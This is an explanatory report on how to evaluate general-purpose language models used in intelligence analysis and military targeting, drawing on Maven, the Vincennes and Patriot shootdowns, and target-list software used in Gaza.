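# Evaluating general-purpose language models used in intelligence analysis and targeting

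## What language models do in intelligence analysis and targeting

General-purpose language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are AI systems trained to produce text. Companies built them for the public and for business, but armed forces and intelligence agencies now use them to search and condense reporting, draft judgements and help put together options for commanders. In these uses, the model is nearly always one component of a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. An evaluator has to find out how much weight that person should give to the model's output, which depends heavily on where in the process the output appears and what other people do with it afterwards.

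### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a stretch of text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The convoy crossed the", it might give "river" 45%, "border" 30% and thousands of other tokens the remainder (the figures are invented). The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model. Developers adjust these numbers during training until the model predicts a huge body of existing text well, then adjust them further so that it follows instructions.

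Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same question can get a different answer on a second run. The model also produces false sentences by the same procedure and in the same fluent prose as true ones, so the wording often doesn't show which are false.

A language model's training data ends at some date and does not include last night's classified reporting. Retrieval gives the model access to newer material. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the best-matching passages in a store of documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model generates its answer from the enlarged prompt. The answers are more current, and the user can check them against the documents. But the search may miss the one report that contradicts the others, and the answer will then read as if that report did not exist. Even when the right passage is in the prompt, the model can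 merge it with a neighbouring one or fill in a missing detail with one that is typical of such cases but does not appear in the documents.

### From raw report to finished assessment

Intelligence work starts with collection, such as debriefing a human source, intercepting a call or taking a satellite image. Specialists translate, transcribe or label the material and issue it as a raw report, which records what a source said or a sensor picked up. The report usually includes some guidance on how far to trust it, such as how the source got the information and when the event took place, as distinct from the date of the report.

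An analyst searches many such reports, weighs them against one another, considers other explanations and drafts an assessment, whose main conclusions are called key judgements. Colleagues and supervisors review the draft, and other agencies may dispute it, before it goes to readers as finished intelligence. In the United States, it must meet the analytic standards, the written rules for intelligence products, which are set out chiefly in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203.

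### The US targeting cycle

Some of that intelligence identifies things a force might act against. The U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, defines a target as an entity or object under consideration for possible engagement or other action, and insists that nothing becomes important as a target merely because it exists. It has to matter to something the adversary does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divide the work into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development and prioritisation, analysis of the available capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and combat assessment. The phases can overlap. Within them, a single target passes through roughly these steps:

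1. Nomination: part of the force, such as its air or land component, proposes a particular person, place or object for possible attack.
2. Vetting: intelligence analysts examine whether the reporting behind the nomination is accurate.
3. Validation: staff check that the target really is what the nominators took it for and that the force may lawfully attack it.
4. No-strike check: staff compare the target with a list of protected places and objects.
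5. Collateral damage estimate: planners estimate the harm that a given weapon would do to civilians and to nearby buildings.
6. Approval: the commander, or someone with delegated authority, accepts the target, with a military lawyer advising.
7. Strike.
8. Damage assessment: analysts work out what the strike did and whether to repeat it.

The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* puts nomination first, then vetting, then validation, followed by listing and prioritisation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01* contains the detailed American rules, with an enclosure on vetting, validation and the management of target lists.

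In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany pointed out that an entity may be on a no-strike list for policy reasons alone, so attacking it does not necessarily break the law. A system that reports only "listed" or "not listed" does not show whether an entity was listed for legal or policy reasons.

Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear too late to include in the plan, usually within the current 24-hour period, which leaves much less time for the same checks.

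*What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, an article in the trade publication Defense One that draws on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes the planning sequence (CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East). The same intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and compiles the no-strike lists of buildings such as schools. If the underlying record of a building is wrong, that one error can put the building in the target database and keep it off the no-strike lists, so comparing them will not expose the mistake.

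### Four roles for the model

A language model can enter this path in four roles, and the consequences of an error grow from each to the next.

The most modest use of language models in this field is finding and summarising reports. The technology is best suited to this work, and the user can still consult the originals. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, gave Microsoft Copilot a handbook, a handbook passage and a mission report to summarise, and found that it kept the essential points through several changes of length and format. They judged this by reading the results, not by scoring them against a set of correct answers. Copilot was then running on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

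To extract facts, the model turns prose into database fields such as name, place, date and function. Other software uses these fields, and most later users never see the sentence they came from.

When a model drafts a judgement, it generates a proposed conclusion and perhaps a probability. Officials disagree about how advanced this use is. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said in a November talk that automated target recognition had "really earned its place", but that automated analysis "doesn't exist today", although AI can help with research and with querying data (Mitchell 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*).

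The most consequential use of language models here is to nominate or rank targets. A person still approves each target, but the model's output largely determines which candidates that person looks at and in what order.

An invented report shows how an error passes through all four. Suppose a human source tells an officer, "My cousin said the group kept rockets in the long warehouse north of the market until last autumn. I hear traders rent it now." The officer files the report on 4 March.

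| Role | Invented output | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | "Source reports rockets kept in warehouse north of market (4 March)." | The cousin, the end date and the traders are gone |
| Extracting facts | Function: weapons storage. Status: active. Last observed: 4 March. | The filing date has become the date of observation |
| Drafting a judgement | "The group very likely stores rockets at the warehouse; two records support this." | The summary and the database entry count as two sources |
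| Ranking targets | Third of 60 storage sites, for recent and corroborated reporting | The recency and the corroboration are both products of the earlier steps |

The ranking follows from the judgement, and the judgement follows from the records, so an evaluator who scored the ranking against the database would find no fault in it. The collateral damage estimate might not reveal the problem either, because planners who believe that the building holds rockets have no reason to count the traders inside. A vetting analyst who opened the original report would quickly see the problem, but whether anyone opens it depends on the design of the screen, the time available and the habits of the staff.

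### Maven and the disputed part of Claude

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces it to Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after staff protests. The data-analytics company Palantir took over and remains the main contractor.

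Maven's bottom layer consists of data feeds, of which Central Command had 179 in 2024. Computer-vision models, trained specifically to recognise objects in images, search satellite and drone pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The results appear on a shared map, where users confirm or reject the labels, compare the aircraft or weapons available for a strike, order the strike and watch its effects. A separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, adds language models. According to CSIS, which reviewed unpublished company documents, the platform's tools let users ask questions about documents they upload, set up interactive assistants and, without writing code, build functions that use a language model.

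The number of Maven Smart System users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

The published evidence of benefit concerns speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 people. An anonymous official credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but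 it gives no error rates, so the claim about rigor and judgment remains unsupported.

Claude, made by Anthropic, was the language model in Maven when the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. Early press accounts described AI tools that helped to pick targets and plan bombing missions, and many readers took that to mean Claude. Defense One disputed this in an analysis published after the strike on a school in Minab. It argued that Claude appears to be an add-on, because the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any large language model, and Palantir's platform offered other models before Claude reached classified networks. According to the analysis, Claude helps to synchronise the other modules and makes the whole system easier to operate, but does not recommend targets directly.

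In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, compares the Pentagon's deployment of Claude to a chatbot that sits "on top" of existing software, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, describes a larger role for language models in an interview that CSIS cites. He said they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

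These accounts conflict less than they appear to. None of them describes Claude approving a target or launching anything. But "add-on" describes the software's architecture, and an evaluator can learn little from it about how much officers rely on the model. If an officer reads the model's summary of a thousand detections instead of the detections themselves, the summary shapes the decision, no matter how late developers added the component that wrote it. The Pentagon evidently could not switch Claude off immediately, either. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the department's AI chief estimated in March that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use over Iran.

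That move has since happened, after a contract dispute over limits on military use. In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all of the Maven work had switched "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models at all and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). As a supplier, Palantir has an interest in saying that operations were not hampered.

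### Agents, and the CIA's machine-written report

Newer tools include agents, programs in which a language model goes beyond answering questions and carries out a series of actions for a user, such as running searches and passing the results to other software. The Department of War, the name the Defense Department now uses, announced a set of agents in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. These agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. However, a tool that reduces a stream of reporting to a short list of targeting options comes very close to nomination, one of the four roles, because a commander cannot choose an option that is not on the list.

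Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* collects opposing views on whether agents can do this work. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the IT company Infosys, argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations per token and so must fail on sufficiently complex tasks. This limit is weaker than it sounds because a model can write out long intermediate working or call other programs, and the argument doesn't provide an error rate for any particular task. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, has seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worries more about a confident agent that runs with no log and no responsible human. A defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that many offices are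 already building their own agents.

In a speech in April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, during a year in which it ran more than 300 AI projects. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said the agency plans to put AI "coworkers" in analysts' software to help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of agents within a decade.

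Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further, describing a report produced without human involvement and a plan to put AI coworkers on every analytic platform within two years. "Without human involvement" rules out the possibility, left open by "generated by AI", that an analyst checked the text against its sources before it went out. Neither account gives the report's subject or any measure of its accuracy. The plan to have AI both draft judgements and check drafts also calls for a specific test, because a model that overlooks a weak source while writing may well overlook it again while checking.

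### Calibration, traceability and automation bias

Calibration is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. If a model attaches 70% to each of a hundred separate statements, about seventy of them should prove true. A single case is weak evidence of calibration, since a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. The U.S. Air Force calls targeting "inherently estimative", so every stage of the cycle involves probabilities, whether or not anyone writes them down. Poor calibration misdirects effort. For example, an officer who reads "90%" beside a warehouse may skip the second look that "60%" would have prompted. The percentage in a model's answer is generated text like the rest of it, and only comparing such percentages with outcomes can show whether they reflect how often the answers are right or are just the numbers that usually appear in such sentences.

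Traceability is the ability to follow each claim back to the original report or record it is based on. In the invented case, this would require a working link from the ranked list, through every step in between, to the words of the source. A citation alone is not enough, because a real report may not support the sentence that cites it, and two citations may lead back to one source, as they did with the warehouse.

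Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. Kahn, who studies it, told Scientific American that she worries about a slightly higher risk just after a change of model. Operators learn by trial and error which outputs need a second look, and after a switch they keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Pressure from superiors could also contribute. One US official told Vincent that staff are not allowed to bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. Because this bias arises when people use the software, testing the model alone cannot reveal it. Evaluators have to test the model, its data and screen, and its users together, as a human-machine team. A common method is to place deliberate mistakes, called seeded errors, in the output and see whether the user catches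 them.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to test than a detector

Testing a single-task detector is comparatively simple. Experts mark every vehicle in a set of images, and their marks serve as ground truth, the independently established correct answer. The evaluator then counts the detector's hits, misses and false alarms. The test images may lack conditions that the detector will face in use, such as snow or camouflage, but everyone agrees on what the task is.

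Users of Maven choose what task to give a language model. One user uploads a stack of interrogation reports and asks for contradictions, while another builds an assistant to track a brigade's fuel supplies. Each new prompt is in effect a new use, and good results on one use are only weak evidence of good results on the next. Evaluators therefore have to decide which uses to cover, even though users will keep inventing new ones.

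Free text is also hard to score. Two summaries of the same report can be worded differently and both be sound, and a summary with no false sentences can still omit a necessary qualifier such as "until last autumn". Someone who knows the subject must compare each output with its sources, which is slow, and competent graders will sometimes disagree. Evaluators must also ask each question more than once, which adds to the work, because the answers can change. When Johansson and Riihonen put the same questions to Copilot on another day, its list of suitable documents changed for no apparent reason, and they concluded that any military application would need extensive testing for consistency.

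Frequent model replacement also complicates evaluation. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, but that security approvals and rebuilding workflows take far longer. The Pentagon now wants several suppliers at once because, Michael says, the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini at the end of August on GenAI.mil, the department's general portal for such tools. Michael has said that Maven's users like the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and find Grok much faster than either. Those comparisons cover only preference and speed. Calibration, traceability and how well users catch errors must be measured again for each version, and a six-month evaluation may end after the version it measured has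 left service.

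## What the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns teach an evaluator

Officers relied on computers to help them decide what to shoot at long before language models existed, and two of the resulting disasters left detailed public records. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American warplane, killing three aircrew. The Patriot computers had incorrect information about the aircraft, but the computer on the Vincennes had correct information, so an evaluator who tested only that computer would have found no fault.

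### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The main source on the Vincennes shootdown is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that joins a powerful radar to computers that track many aircraft at once. Aegis does not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had to. One clue is the aircraft's transponder, which replies to a radio query with a code. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode 3, only military aircraft use Mode 2, and Mode 4 is encrypted so that only friendly forces can reply.

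On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The Iranian air force shared the airfield with airliners and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. US intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Fogarty's team reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and testimony. Times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

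| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet, Mode 3 code 6760 | An operator enters it as "unknown, assumed enemy", the standing label for aircraft coming out of Iran |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet; track number changes from 4474 to 4131 | The identification supervisor looks at the airline schedule |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | The supervisor reports a Mode 2 code and a "possible F-14"; another operator labels the track F-14 on the large screen |
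| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an inbound F-14 and gets permission to engage, after a warning; an officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | The captain holds his fire as the aircraft passes 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, the tactical information coordinator begins to report falling altitude |
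| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turns the firing key at 06:54:05; the first missile hits 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet |

The airliner climbed until it was hit and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway. Yet the ship's report after the shootdown described an aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots and transmitting the Mode 2 code of an Iranian F-14. Fogarty traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to the moment when the airliner passed through that altitude as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Witnesses had evidently moved a later reading to an earlier time. People interviewed after a test can make the same mistake, so an evaluator needs a recording of what each person saw and said during the test.

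### Where the F-14 came from

The Mode 2 code probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen, but the device that queried transponders covered only a window of fixed length, which he had to move by hand. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have answered. The screen did not show whether the code came from the aircraft he had selected, and Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the query follow the selected aircraft automatically.

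The change of track number created another opportunity for confusion. The frigate USS Sides had reported the airliner over the ships' data link as 4131, and the Vincennes's system correctly adopted that number and dropped its own, 4474. Three minutes later, the British warship HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. At 06:52, an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and got that aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft shared the number 4131. But someone could still have typed the old number, and 448 knots is much closer than the airliner's actual 380 to the speed the crew reported. The tapes cannot establish whether the old number misled the crew, because investigators could not extract what the captain and his two senior assistants had called up on their consoles.

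The crew also failed to identify the airliner from the flight schedule. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor who checked the schedule found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai are in different time zones, and the flight was late.

The captain also treated the aircraft's silence as a sign that it was hostile, although an airliner could easily have failed to reply. Fogarty concluded that its pilot, busy climbing and talking to two control centres, was probably not listening to the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. Of the 150 challenges US ships in the area had issued over the previous month, only two went to airliners, so crews had seen little of how an airliner responds.

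### Scenario fulfillment, and the dispute over it

The coordinator reported a descent while his own display showed a climb, and this is the hardest thing to explain. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who proposed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that someone under stress and already convinced of a story may unconsciously reject or distort whatever doesn't fit. In this account, the Mode 2 report convinced the coordinator that he was watching an F-14 attack, and he then mistook the climb for the dive that an attack required. Others relied on what he told them. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the report of a descent without looking at the readout in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

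The evidence for this explanation is thin. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and Fogarty wrote only that stress and distortion "may have" played a major role. He also raised a simpler possibility, that the coordinator confused altitude with range, which really was falling, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Three other crew members backed the report of a descent, but nobody established whether they did so independently.

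An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Crews would all watch the same climbing aircraft, but only half would see it labeled as an F-14. If mainly the crews who saw the label reported a descent, expectation would be the likely cause. If both groups reported one equally often, the display layout would be the more likely cause.

The senior officers who endorsed the findings disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it decided the outcome, since the captain already faced an unidentified aircraft that was closing on him and ignoring warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that the captain "never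 received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft was not part of the fight. On that reading, the decisive error was labeling the aircraft an assumed enemy at the start, because the crew then had to prove it innocent within minutes. Crist evidently saw a problem there too, since he ordered a correction to the guidance, which treated every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy.

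Fogarty found no negligence by US personnel and said Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near a battle, while Crowe held Iran principally responsible. Fogarty also recorded that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunfight. Crist reported an administrative censure. According to a Department of Defense memorandum, the Secretary of Defense ordered him to withdraw it.

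The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft and reached a different conclusion. Two operators read its Mode 3 code and altitude and took it for a regular Iranian passenger flight. They recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and partly because of past experience, and turned his attention elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because he also considered how close the aircraft would come to his own ship, and he was not in a gunfight. Still, it shows that a crew could get the right answer from data of this kind. The Department of Defense timeline contains no message passing that conclusion to the Vincennes.

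### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles, classifies them and launches interceptors. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was used to stop ballistic missiles, and crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, mainly objects in *Patriot Wars* that automatic mode gives crews few points at which to influence an engagement. The designers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies.

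On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery as the aircraft began its descent. The computer's criteria were far broader than the known Iraqi threat required, because programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and launched. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed.

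Several other safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could query in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

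US Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed on both points but also treated the procedures as part of the cause. Its finding is more useful to an evaluator because a crew that correctly follows a bad procedure will repeat the mistake.

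Eleven days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. Public accounts differ. According to Central Command's version, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, a command centre agreed, and a second battery made the same mistake seconds later. Their agreement made them all "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered a launch.

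Hawley attributes the error to a false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference. After the Tornado shootdown, he writes, commanders had kept launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before firing. The officer in the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired once it was ready. If Hawley is right, the human check that commanders had added after one shootdown triggered the next, because the officer didn't know or remember what switching to ready would do.

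### Rare errors and a sky full of friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance and called its missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and at least eight of those engagements worked. The panel blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three shortfalls: Mode 4 identification performed very poorly, air defence systems shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war crews fought. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged.

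That ratio makes even a very accurate classifier dangerous. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a system recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties would then produce about nine correct alarms and four false ones, so almost a third of the alarms would point at friends. The real record was two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements by US units, or 18%, as Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculated. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

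Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. To show with 95% confidence that a system errs less often than that, a tester would need about 61,000 independent friendly flights without a mistake, far more than any live trial could include. A tester can instead stage the conditions in which a mistake is most likely, such as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder descending towards a battery.

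### Three faults and the tests that would have exposed them

On the Vincennes, people misread correct data. Fogarty recommended a suitable test, in which some of the target drones in live missile exercises would fly like airliners, with airliner codes, close to simulated hostile targets. An evaluator could add a false F-14 report on the internal circuit, then compare every altitude the crew called out with the recorded one. The ship's training had an important gap. In an exercise in the Philippines that May, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft among other traffic, but they relied mainly on Mode 4 to tell friend from enemy, and airliners can't answer in Mode 4.

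Component testing would have missed the problem, because it compares the radar's altitude with the true altitude, and those matched. Technicians who examined the Vincennes's tapes said the data was as good as any they had worked with. To look for the same problem with a language model, an evaluator can give analysts an accurate summary from the model and a confident but wrong remark from a colleague, then check which ends up in their assessment.

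The Patriot crews accepted a wrong machine classification. An evaluator can test for this by feeding false missile tracks to a trained crew, among many friendly aircraft, and counting how many of the false tracks the crew refuses to engage. Hawley reports that operational tests had revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem and operator training did not include a warning about it, so users went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Nobody had examined as rigorously whether a crew would catch the machine's mistakes. Hawley traces the shootdowns to these earlier decisions and warns against blaming the operators too much.

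The F/A-18 case calls for another test, in which two stations receive the same faulty input. Their agreement should not make anyone more confident, just as the summary and the database entry in the warehouse example did not count as two sources.

Missing context contributed to both disasters. The Vincennes crew lacked a usable flight schedule, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait lacked the Mode 1 codes and the wider air picture. The strike on the school at Minab raises a similar question about whether a database entry was still current. To test how a crew handles missing context, an evaluator removes one input at a time, such as a data link or an up-to-date schedule, and checks whether the crew notices the gap and becomes more cautious.

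Testing components separately is not enough, because each can pass while the connection between them fails. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's transponder before the engines started, and the battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout the engagement. After the shootdown, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a query and a reply with a control authority after take-off, which would test the whole connection in flight. Even a good test is useful only if someone acts on the result. The Defense Science Board noted that many training exercises had shown how poorly Mode 4 performed, and it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

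### How far the comparison goes

Aegis and Patriot applied programmed rules to sensor measurements, and investigators could check what a person had said against a recorded number. A language model generates free text from reports that may themselves be wrong, and often there is no recording that shows what was true. An analyst preparing a planned target may also have days, whereas Crowe put the interval between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that stress will explain an analyst's errors or that extra time will prevent them.

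Three shootdowns also cannot show how often crews overrule a machine correctly, because inquiries rarely examine cases in which nobody fired. Results from one organisation may not apply to another. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. Mistaken shootdowns have continued. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that during the carrier Truman's 2024–25 deployment to the Middle East, an escorting US cruiser shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s.

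The Vincennes is also a poor example of automation bias, because its crew believed what a colleague said over a correct readout. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. Training people to distrust the machine could have saved the Tornado, but it would have been the wrong training for the Vincennes crew. A test of a human-machine team therefore has to count both the wrong outputs that users accept and the right ones they reject.

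The tactical information coordinator on the Vincennes, rather than Aegis, is the closest parallel to a language model. The captain heard the altitude from an adviser, who had heard it from the coordinator, and neither looked at the number. A model that condenses reports for an officer also sits between the data and the decision. Its errors don't come from fatigue or fear, but an evaluator can use the same check, comparing each statement that reached the officer with the record as it stood at that moment.

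## Algorithmic target lists in Gaza and Iran

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries judged one aircraft at a time. Software helped armed forces strike thousands of targets within weeks in Gaza from October 2023 and in Iran from February 2026. The evidence about these campaigns is much poorer. Fogarty had the data tapes from the Vincennes, but most of what the public knows about Gaza and Iran comes from anonymous officers, military spokespeople and journalists who cannot inspect the systems.

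News coverage often calls all of this software "AI", but the programs behind the best-known target lists are not language models.

| System | What it produces | Language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender (Israel) | A score for each person, for likely membership of an armed group | No |
| The Gospel (Israel) | Buildings and other structures to consider for attack | No |
| Where's Daddy? (Israel) | An alert when a marked person's phone reaches a given place, often the family home | No |
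| Commercial tools bought through Microsoft (Israel) | Transcripts, translations and search results | Some of them |
| Unit 8200's smaller models (Israel) | Translations, and conversations sorted by content | Yes |
| Unit 8200's large model (Israel) | Answers to questions about intercepted conversations | Yes, but its use is unconfirmed |
| Maven (United States) | A shared map of detections and targets, with text tools on top | As one component |

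Unit 8200 is the signals intelligence division of the Israeli military.

### How Lavender and the Gospel work

The fullest account of Lavender is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. It draws on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said developers gave the program data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program identified features they shared, then looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave nearly everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by Unit 8200's commander describes a similar machine and lists features that could raise a rating, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Officers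 chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 lecture by the unit's head of AI and concluded that the tool he described, either Lavender or a similar tool, used positive-unlabelled learning, in which an algorithm learns from a group of known positives and a much larger group that nobody has checked. The Lieber Institute at West Point instead describes Lavender as supervised learning on labelled data. If nobody confirmed which people in the training data were civilians, an evaluator cannot use that data to reliably count how often the tool wrongly flags them.

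According to +972's sources, the army used Lavender only as an aid until about two weeks into the war, when it let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the program marked 37,000 people. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he "had zero added value as a human". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day, checking only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice.

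The Gospel lists structures. Common Dreams reports that +972's earlier investigation of it relied on seven current and former intelligence officials. A later Washington Post investigation, which drew on more than a dozen people, describes the Gospel as software that uses hundreds of predictive algorithms to search intercepted calls, satellite images and social networks for the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank. The Post's sources also said that Lavender's estimates feed into the Gospel, so the two systems may be less separate than most accounts suggest.

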